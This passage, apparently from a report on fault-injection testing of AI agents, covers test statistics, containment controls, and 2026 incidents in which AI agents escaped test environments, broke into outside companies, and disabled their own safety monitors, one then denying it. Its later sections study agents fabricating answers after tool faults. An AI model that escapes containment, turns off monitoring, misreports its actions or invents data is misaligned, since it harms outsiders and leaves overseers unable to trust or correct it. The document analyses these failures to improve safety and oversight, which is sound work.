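n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 430 runs

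The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, or power. The middle term measures how much individual results vary, and the last term is the square of the fall in success. Detecting a fall half as large therefore takes roughly four times as many runs.

Running the same tasks with and without the fault reduces the number of runs needed, because some tasks are hard in both conditions and their failures cancel out in the comparison. The table uses the formula for paired results from *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026). The correlation measures how closely success on a task without the fault is associated with success on the same task with it.

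| Fall in success rate | Separate tasks: runs in each group | Same tasks, correlation 0.5: pairs of runs | Same tasks, highest possible correlation: pairs of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 93% | 2,210 | 1,119 | 385 |
| 95% to 90% | 432 | 227 | 150 |
| 95% to 85% | 138 | 77 | 71 |

Kotawala examined 40 comparisons between language models on a public leaderboard and found that pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. The reduction in a fault experiment could be larger or smaller, and a short pilot can estimate it.

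*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises calculating statistical power before running the experiment, and using McNemar's test for paired pass/fail results. The test ignores tasks that have the same result with and without the injected fault. Suppose 15 out of 230 tasks succeed only without the fault and 4 only with it. If the fault made no difference, those 19 tasks should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

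The 230 tasks should all be different. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, then 440 runs spread over 20 tasks measure an agent's general success rate only about as precisely as one run on each of 60 tasks.

### Testing the claim that simple agents recover better

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents on scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, using state checks throughout. The paper is dated January 2025 but came out in January 2026. Its basic measure is passᵏ, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task.

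This measure distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass⁵ of 0.9⁵, or 59%. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth has a pass⁵ of 90%. The estimate of passᵏ for a task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 runs, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass² is 62%. One coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run, but its pass⁵ was 15.5%.

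Gupta combines this measure with two kinds of stress in what the paper calls a reliability surface:

R(k, ε, λ) = average passᵏ over all tasks, with wording changed by ε and faults at level λ

At ε = 0.1, the request uses synonyms, other date formats or a different order. At ε = 0.2, it may also include irrelevant details, corrections or a full paraphrase. None of these changes affects the correct final state. At λ = 0.2, about 17.5% of tool calls hit a fault, which can be a timeout, a rate-limit error, a partial reply, a changed data format or stale data.

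The main experiment used 20 tasks, three levels of ε, two levels of λ, two agent designs and two runs of each combination. This gave 480 runs, or episodes, for each of two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Another 320 episodes tested particular types of fault, for a total of 1,280.

Changing the wording had the clearest effect. Gemini succeeded in 155 of 160 episodes (96.9%) with the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with the wording changed at ε = 0.2. A gap this large would be very unlikely by chance if the episodes were independent, but they all come from the same 20 tasks. GPT-4o did about as well as Gemini overall but cost 82 times as much.

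Other results are weaker. Gupta reports that rate-limit errors did the most damage, but their success rate was only 2.5 percentage points below that of mixed faults, a difference of two episodes out of 80. The paper also gives Gemini a pass² of 84.0% under combined stress. Each point on the surface rests on 40 pairs of runs (20 tasks with two agent designs), so pass² should be a multiple of 2.5%, which 84.0% is not.

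The paper's claim about simple agents compares ReAct, a design in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with Reflexion, which adds a step where the model reviews its failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). Gupta calls ReAct's recovery superior but reports no significance test. Together the two designs recovered from 73 of 99 faults, or 73.7%. If both really had this recovery rate, the standard error of the difference between them would be

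√(0.737 × 0.263 × (1/47 + 1/52)) ≈ 0.089

The observed difference is 0.135, so z is 0.135 / 0.089, or about 1.5, and p is about 0.13. Two equally good designs would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 3-point advantage for Reflexion to a 31-point advantage for ReAct. These figures overstate the evidence, because the calculation treats faults in the same task as independent.

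The success rates also do not show which design recovers better. Faults cut ReAct's success rate by 7.5 points and Reflexion's by 10, a difference of three episodes out of 120. ReAct may well recover better, but the experiment would have needed about 150 faults for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 81% and 67%. Both models are also several generations old, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about current agents.

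### Repairing the agent and testing it again

Suppose an experiment exposes a weakness, and the travel agent's developers add a rule that the agent must not pay for a hotel until the flight is certain. To test the rule, they should rerun all the tasks with both the old and new versions, each with and without the fault. Rerunning only the tasks that failed would be misleading, because an agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would pass about 80% of them on a second attempt without any repair.

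The fault-free runs show whether the repair made normal service worse. Suppose the old version succeeds 95% of the time normally and 70% under the fault, while the repaired version succeeds 90% and 80% of the time. The gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to 10, but 5 points of that 15-point reduction come from worse normal service.

The second round should also include a fault that the developers did not use when they designed the repair. In image recognition, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that training a model on some kinds of artificial image corruption did not transfer well to others. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) warned that improvements on any fixed set of corruptions may generalise poorly to dissimilar ones. It also noted that researchers had begun to keep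 the test corruptions out of training, since a model can otherwise adapt to the test.

The same problem can make an AI agent's progress look much larger than it is. Suppose customers encounter ten equally common faults, and the agent handles each correctly half the time. The developers test three of the faults and raise the success rate on those to 95%, while the other seven stay at 50%. The test shows a success rate of 95%, but the rate across all ten faults is only 63.5%.

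The new fault should be a different kind of fault from the old one. After developers fix how the agent responds to a timeout, they will learn more by testing it with an outdated price than with a longer timeout. Once they have used the result to change the agent, that fault is no longer new, so they need another for the next round.

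## How failure experiments are kept within bounds

Even a well-designed experiment can do harm, so engineers also have to limit its blast radius, the most harm it could do. In an ordinary web service, they do this mainly by limiting how many users are included. An AI agent can also send messages, spend money and look for other ways to finish its task, so a test that includes no customers can still harm people outside it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into another company's systems.

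### Limiting what a test can reach

The best scope is the smallest one that can still answer the question. To learn what the travel agent does when flight search fails after a hotel payment, the engineer needs to break only that tool, at that moment, on a fixed number of trips. If the test covers 50 trips with a payment limit of $400 each, the agent can spend at most $20,000. But a reliable answer may take hundreds of trips, and few companies would put that many customers through a broken booking, so it makes sense to start with an isolated copy of the system.

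The copy uses the same model, instructions and agent program as the live system, but with simulated flight, hotel and payment services. Before the first run, the engineer should try to reach an outside system from inside the copy and confirm that the attempt fails. The engineer can then repeat the fault a thousand times without buying a real ticket. A copy always leaves something out, such as how a real hotel's software responds to a duplicate request, so a live test may still be necessary. The engineer should run it only after the agent handles the fault in the copy, and should begin with a very small share of customers.

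The agent's credentials, the passwords and keys that let it use other systems, also need limits. A payment key that works only with the simulated bank cannot buy a real ticket, even if the agent's request reaches a real airline. For a live test, the key should work only for the chosen accounts, carry a spending cap and expire when the test ends. The payment service should enforce the cap. Telling the model to spend no more than $400 is much weaker, because the model may ignore the instruction when something goes wrong, and the test is meant to show how it behaves then.

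### Stopping a test and undoing its effects

A stop condition is a measured limit that automatically ends the experiment when the system crosses it. For the travel agent, it could be any payment outside the test accounts, any connection to an unlisted system, or a rise in errors among customers outside the experiment. The monitor that checks these limits should run where the agent cannot change it. It should also end the experiment if measurements stop arriving, because that can mean the monitor has broken.

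The damage depends heavily on how quickly the run is stopped. Suppose the agent goes wrong and makes three $300 bookings a minute. An automatic stop after six minutes limits the damage to 18 bookings, or $5,400. If a person takes two and a half hours to end the run, the agent makes 450 bookings costing $135,000. The engineer should count a run that ended this way as a failure, since leaving it out would make the agent look safer than it is.

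Stopping an agent during a test does not cancel the bookings it has already made, so engineers also need a way to remove the fault, restore the data and reverse the payments. They should rehearse this recovery beforehand, because recovery code rarely runs and may contain mistakes. The fault should expire after a set time in case the program that injects it crashes before removing it. Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending a customer's passport number to a stranger, so the test must make them impossible.

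One named person should be on duty throughout, with the authority to halt the run without asking anyone. The run should restart only after the team has found out what went wrong and someone has then approved the restart.

Customers, hotels and software suppliers that the test could affect should agree to it in advance. A hotel that knows about the test can ignore a false reservation instead of turning away a paying guest to honor it. Nobody can ask for advance consent from people the agent reaches by accident, so they depend on the isolation working and on the company telling them quickly if it fails.

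Finally, the team needs to record every tool call, fault, alert and human decision in storage the agent cannot alter. It then needs to assign each weakness it finds an owner, a repair deadline and a date for repeating the test.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, covers some of these controls in its Agentic AI Lens, a set of guidelines for companies that build AI agents. *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends injecting faults at least monthly, outside the live system. Each experiment should have written criteria for which fallback should take over, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery may take. Automated checks should block the release of any version that fails. Every quarter, operations staff should also cause failures in a realistic environment to practise their response. Companies should record each finding and track it until it is fixed.

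The guidance does not mention stop conditions, a way to undo the test's effects or the consent of third parties. These omissions matter less when every outside service is simulated. But a test environment can be separate from the live system and still have a route to the internet, as OpenAI's did in July.

### Weighing a test's benefit against its risk

Suppose an experiment on the travel agent has a 0.2 chance of finding a serious weakness, and the company has a 0.5 chance of then repairing it. Left alone, the weakness has a 0.3 chance of causing a $1 million loss. The expected benefit of the test is

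0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × $1,000,000 = $30,000

A hypothetical test costs $10,000 to run and would do $10 million of damage if it escaped its limits. Whether to run it depends strongly on the chance of an escape.

| Chance of an escape | Expected damage from an escape | Net benefit of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | +$20,000 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | +$10,000 |
| 0.2% | $20,000 | $0 |
| 0.3% | $30,000 | −$10,000 |

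The test's value also depends on how likely the company is to fix what it finds. If a fix were certain, the benefit would double to $60,000, and the test would be worth running at any escape risk below 0.5%. Every test would lose money if the company never fixed anything.

Nobody can tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.3% risk by experience at this scale. The company would need about 1,500 tests in a row without an escape to be 95% confident that the risk was below 0.2%, so it has to estimate the risk from how often its barriers fail. Two independent barriers that each fail in 4% of tests give a combined risk of 0.16%, which is just low enough. But if there is also a 1% chance of a single flaw that defeats both, such as a shared password, the risk rises to about 1.2% and the test loses $96,000 on average.

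The calculation also depends on who pays for the damage. If the company pays for only a tenth of it and outsiders bear the rest, a test with a 0.3% risk has an expected gain of $17,000 for the company but an expected loss of $10,000 for everyone combined. If a $10 million loss would bankrupt the company, it has a further reason to refuse the test, whatever the expected value.

Frequent testing makes isolation more important. If earlier tests have found the obvious weaknesses, the chance of finding another may fall from 0.2 to 0.1, which halves the benefit of each test to $15,000. Each further test then loses $5,000 if it has a 0.1% risk of escape, but gains $5,000 if it cannot escape. AWS's monthly schedule is therefore much easier to justify for isolated copies than for anything connected to the outside world.

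### Tests that reached outsiders in 2026

The best-known escape happened during tests of hacking ability, which did not inject faults but needed the same limits as failure experiments. OpenAI asked several models to find and exploit flaws in practice software. The models were meant to work offline, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they reached the internet, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

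Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a several-day hack that the agents coordinated on the message board.

Hugging Face had to respond to the attack without knowing who was behind it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it publicly five days before OpenAI came forward. Fortune (2026) reports that the models hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes how OpenAI's agents had also posted messages on a German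 wiki in June, leaving its administrator to delete pages.

OpenAI's account and its later announcements make it possible to compare the missing controls with the changes it made.

| Control | What went wrong | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Agents that should have stayed offline reached the internet | Stronger isolation, designed so that one breach alone does not give an agent internet access |
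| Automatic alerts and stops | OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning were not running on these tests | Monitoring of all tool-using training and tests for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so |
| Authority to halt | A team saw forbidden internet access in late May, but the people leading the response in July did not know how serious it was | Clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart |
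| Repair before restarting | OpenAI fixed part of the problem in early July and resumed testing, and agents were online again by 8 July | A review of individual workloads before they resume |

OpenAI had other warnings besides the one in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

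OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards in customers' versions to measure what the models could do. In a later experiment, it found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and agent program could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. Removing safeguards can be reasonable in a test of maximum ability, but the outer limits then have to be stronger than usual, and in this case the monitoring was weaker.

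Task difficulty also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

An AI agent that cannot finish its task may exceed its permissions, which is a particular danger in fault injection because it can make a task impossible on purpose. For example, a travel agent whose flight search is permanently broken may look for flights through systems it has no permission to use. Engineers should give the agent an acceptable way to stop, such as telling the customer that it cannot finish, and score this as a success when the task really is impossible. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards models for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

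The new controls delay training and require more computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, and that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. In the earlier calculation, the controls would add to the test's $10,000 cost but reduce the expected damage by making escape less likely.

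On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. The evaluations lacked verified isolation. Anthropic later temporarily halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own findings.

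### The incident of 20 September and what followed

OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot". OpenAI's next incident therefore offers some evidence on whether companies learn from serious failures, a recurring question in the debate about tolerating small AI failures.

On 20 September, a model in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case, its written argument that the training run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but monitors did detect the breach.

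The monitoring system flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July, agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for days before a security alert led OpenAI to investigate.

But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Roughly nine-tenths of the time between the breach and the stop passed after OpenAI knew about the problem. In August, the company had told staff to pause a run after the most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was in that category, the run continued for about two hours too long.

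OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack on Hugging Face through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point where the agents broke in. This is weaker evidence than the September alert, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the July attack to improve its monitors, while the September breach was a new case. The September breach also involved far less activity than the July attack, so the new controls may not be the reason it did less harm.

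Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after July were not enough. OpenAI added two independent barriers, either of which would have blocked the September breach, and abandoned training of the model involved. It also paused training of its most capable models while teams of AI agents tried to break out of its research environments.

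A deliberate failure test of OpenAI's containment found weaknesses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that the agents escaped isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and improved its shutdown systems before resuming training on 1 October.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood, in a separate pilot review, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had also told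 more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Two further incidents occurred within a week of the restart, both during ordinary coding work inside OpenAI. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent switched off safety alerts on 3 October, and another removed a monitor on 6 October and then denied it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI has since updated the program that reviews its coding agents' actions so that it blocks attempts to disable monitoring. The company admits it cannot yet explain why the agents behaved this way.

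In November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that another research model had tried to get online after part of its test environment broke down. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published later that month, says OpenAI should train its most advanced models without live internet access. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

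OpenAI made repairs after each incident and detected the September breach much faster. However, later incidents exposed weaknesses that earlier repairs had not covered, including an automatic stop that failed and monitors that agents could switch off. The public record does not show whether escapes are becoming rarer, because OpenAI has not said how many comparable tests it runs. OpenAI is also searching its old records more thoroughly, which would turn up more incidents even if new ones were becoming rarer.

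### Legal duties and safety cases

European law requires some of these controls, but much of it applies only to particular uses of AI. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup systems as one way to do this. It does not require fault injection. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the start of this duty to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. The travel agent would not normally count as high-risk, but a bank's system for assessing loan applicants would.

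Article 60 comes closest to the controls described above. It has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they go on the market. A national authority must approve the developer's test plan, and the test can normally last at most six months, with one possible extension. Participants must usually give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the developer must immediately reduce the danger or, failing that, suspend or end the test.

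Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against adversarial attacks, reduce serious risks, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. It is therefore open to dispute how far Article 55 applies to an internal research model, like the main one behind the Hugging Face attack.

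Since 17 January 2025, the EU's financial resilience regulation, 2022/2554, has required all but the smallest financial firms to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year, fix the weaknesses they find and check that the fixes work. Firms that the authorities select must also simulate attacks on their live systems, generally every three years, and take measures to limit the damage. The rules apply to an AI system if a bank relies on it for a critical function.

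In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI is harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power.

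OpenAI's proposal contains several of the controls that were missing in July. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists tamper-proof records of what agents did, live monitoring and alerts that can pause a run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, adds that several senior managers would review each case and any of them could veto the run. Managers in charge of training would also answer for incidents in their performance reviews.

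One proposed rule would pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. This rule alone would not have ended the run on 20 September, because a reviewer acknowledged the alert within minutes and the run continued anyway. A safer rule would pause the run first and let it continue only after somebody showed that the alert was false.

The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, while the October incidents happened when OpenAI's staff were using models for everyday work. OpenAI has since said it plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of workload, and to shut down automatically any workload that falls short. For now, the company both writes these rules and judges whether it has met them. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body for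 AI safety by early 2027.

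## What injected faults show about current AI agents

After a fault, an AI agent may give up too early, keep repeating a call that can't succeed, or answer confidently from bad data. Tests that count these failures separately are more useful than those that combine them in an overall score, such as the one that fell 60% when Iannillo and colleagues injected faults with MCP-Injector.

### Invented answers

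Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested each agent on 30 multi-step tasks in a real file system with databases and a local web server. They broke one chosen tool call per run, using nine types of fault. Some faults cleared on half of all retries, and others never cleared. Every task had a second route to the answer, so this was a fairer test of recovery than MCP-Injector's, where a permanent fault usually disabled every tool.

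A judge model compared each final answer with the known correct one. A run counted as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable. Runs that ended without any answer also counted as honest failures, which is a generous label for them. As a check, two other models graded a sample of runs and agreed with each other on 94% of the grades.

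| Agent's model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |

These figures cover only the 2,100 runs with a planned fault, and some of the wrong answers might have occurred without one. But the type of fault clearly mattered, as a selection of the nine shows:

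| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial or altered data, no error message | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

The rate for partial data is probably an underestimate. In 84 of the 307 runs where this fault occurred, it changed nothing, for example because the tool had returned only one row, so there was nothing to cut.

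Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the fault than on the model. By their measure, the type of fault explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%. Both figures are small, though, and the choice of model still matters a good deal, since DeepSeek-V4 fabricated less than a third as often as Claude Haiku 4.5.

Permission errors look almost impossible to overcome partly because agents were not allowed to change a file's permissions. When this was allowed, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on these faults rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The study counts this as recovery, but someone may have locked the file deliberately.

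### Why loud errors often do less harm than silent ones

In one of the study's runs, a tool returned only half the rows, without an error message. The agent added them up correctly and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750. If the tool had rejected the request, the agent would have had a reason to try again, look for another source or report the problem, but the reply looked complete. A reader would have needed the missing rows to see that the answer was wrong.

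Kaynar and colleagues broke the same tool call in three ways to test whether the content of the reply affected how often agents fabricated answers. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it refused the request. This is the study's best evidence about what causes fabrication, because the faults differed only in the content of the reply. The gap between partial data and refusal was wide for DeepSeek-V4 (25% against 0%) but small for Llama-3.1-8B (37% against 33%).

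Agents also fabricated less in runs where they had retried a visibly failing call several times. This doesn't show that retrying prevents fabrication, since those runs involved a different mix of faults and models. When the data was partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found a similar difference in what agents notice. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and silently corrupted data as a problem in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so some of that 58.8% may be false alarms.

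Noticing a problem is often not enough. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents to count the catalogue records that matched several conditions, while the catalogue silently ignored or misapplied one of them. The catalogue returned only a number, so an agent could not detect the fault without further queries.

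The agent program could count again to check whether the search had ignored a condition. If a city has 200 hotels, the number with a pool and the number without one should add up to 200. If the search ignores the pool condition, it returns 200 both times, and the sum is 400. When the program only warned the agents that a count had failed this check, seven open models still gave a wrong answer in 70.1% of runs, compared with 74.0% without any check. Telling them that they could also answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2%. Withholding the suspect number cut it to 1.7%, mostly because the agents then gave no number.

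Such faults are common outside the laboratory. Dip and colleagues sent queries containing plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed filter, to 15 public research databases, and 11 of them returned results for at least one faulty query without reporting an error. One returned count was 691 times too large.

Loud errors can still ruin a task. In one experiment in Sachin Gupta's *AgentFaultBench* (2026), agents had to file an issue and write a report in GitLab, a system for managing software projects. When the server rejected their first three attempts to change anything, agents using GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini completed none of 192 runs. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), Woo, Conde and Reviriego found that five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters retried a call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. With a loud error, though, somebody can see that the task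 has failed and do something about it.

### Checking the agent with a second model

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a Monitor, a second model that supervises the agent. The Monitor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. After an error appears, the Monitor reviews every later step and can send the agent an instruction, such as to stop repeating a call that cannot succeed.

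The final answer then goes through checks written mostly in ordinary code. The code looks for the stated values in the tool outputs and recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. A model makes only the last check, whether the agent answered the question. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once. In an earlier version, a model alone judged whether answers were fabricated, and its 118 vetoes rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

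The Monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% of faulted runs and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. It helped least with partial data, the most dangerous fault, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The Monitor intervenes only after an error, and partial data produces none, so it did not act in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. The recalculation does not help either, because $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

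Supervision also required many extra model calls, averaging 6.4 per run for agents that took about 11 steps. The two Llama agents gained most. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. Some of the benefit may therefore come from adding a stronger model, so a company should compare the Monitor with using that model as the agent.

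A simpler remedy, an instruction never to invent data, cut fabrication to 13.7% but did not help with partial data, where an agent can report the wrong total without inventing anything. Removing the agents' step-by-step reasoning raised fabrication to 25.6%, which suggests reasoning sometimes lets them catch incomplete data.

### Faults in the model's own replies

An agent also depends on the connection to the company that hosts its model. AgentChaos, a tool released in 2026, intercepts the model's replies before they reach the agent program. It can replace a reply with an error or empty text, garble it, put it in the wrong format, or cut it to 30% of its length.

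According to AgentChaos's web page, its developers tested five agent programs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Seed-1.8. Success on a set of short programming problems fell by as much as 49 percentage points, averaged over the types of fault. The worst affected was MapCoder, in which a planner, a coder and a debugger work one after another. According to the package page, a single early fault could cut success by up to 84 points in such a pipeline, where every later stage builds on the damaged reply.

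Truncation did the most harm, and diagnostic methods identified it as the cause of a failure only 4.3% of the time. A truncated plan may still look like a plan. Garbled text is easier to recognise, and it reduced performance by less than 7 points. An engineer who sees only the bad result might replace the model and leave the faulty connection in place.

In the project's published results, only MapCoder ranked the same with all four models; it was always the worst of the four agent programs compared. EvoMAC lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but the second most with each of the other three models. So two of the broader conclusions on the project's page need qualifying: that the ranking of programs was identical for all four models, and that design therefore determines robustness.

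The project also reports that the differences between designs disappeared under persistent faults. These faults broke every reply from the model, and no agent program can do much without a model. As with MCP-Injector's permanent errors, this result mainly measures how much agents depend on whatever has failed, and it gives little evidence about recovery.

Mini-SE, a single agent with tools, had the smallest loss, at 0.87 points. Its only test was SWE-bench Pro, a different set of programming tasks, and an agent that solves few tasks without faults has few points to lose. The small drop therefore doesn't establish that this design is the most robust.

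### Messages that go missing between agents

When several agents share a task, one agent's message may be the next one's only source of information. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied this with 100 tasks in online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, programming and office work. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, and arranged the agents in three ways:

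- In the sequential team, a worker gathers evidence and passes it through a verifier to the agent that decides.
- In the hierarchical team, a supervisor delegates the task, receives the worker's evidence and decides.
- In the flat team, the evidence goes through the verifier, but a second copy also goes straight to the deciding agent.

Of 15,882 runs in which a fault reached its target, 80.2% failed. That rate overstates how often customers would receive a wrong answer, because a run with a correct answer could still fail if it lacked the right supporting evidence. In one forum task, for instance, a message to the verifier lost three required pieces of evidence. The verifier accepted the message and the final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure.

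The effect of a lost message depended on when it was lost. If the worker never received the request, no agent did the work. If the worker lost the reply from a website's administration page, it could often consult the page again. This kind of loss occurred in 110 runs with DeepSeek in the sequential and hierarchical teams. The worker later received another table of data in 82 of them, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. In these two teams, losing a message from the worker to the next agent made the run fail, because by then no agent was still consulting the website.

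The flat team succeeded in 53.0% of all faulted runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential team and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Much of this advantage comes from the test's design, which damaged one copy of the evidence and left the other intact. The advantage nearly disappeared when the fault came before the worker had produced any evidence to copy. Changing the model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, while changing to the flat team rescued 19.3–27.0%.

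Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning that the run continued without any immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when a message arrived incomplete and zero when the worker's evidence never arrived or missed its deadline. Silent failures occurred in about 17% of runs in both the sequential and flat teams, but they made up 18.6% of all failures in the sequential team and 51.6% in the flat team. The flat team's share was higher because the second copy had removed mostly loud failures, the same selection effect as in firefighting.

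The most dangerous type of fault depended on the task. In the flat team, messages with altered content caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of programming runs. Incomplete messages caused 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of programming runs to fail. An engineer who tested only one kind of task could easily prepare for the wrong fault.

Zhou and colleagues also tested two protections. One resends lost requests and ignores duplicates, and the other checks the evidence and fetches it again if something is missing or inconsistent. Of 106 failures without protection, the first rescued 67.9% and the second rescued the remaining 32.1%. The researchers matched these protections to the faults they injected, so real faults would probably leave more failures. When the fault also damaged the newly fetched evidence, the combined protections rescued none of 18 runs in the sequential team.

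### A faulty member of the team

A message can also arrive intact but contain an agent's mistakes. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied six teams of agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The researchers either rewrote one agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes directly into its messages.

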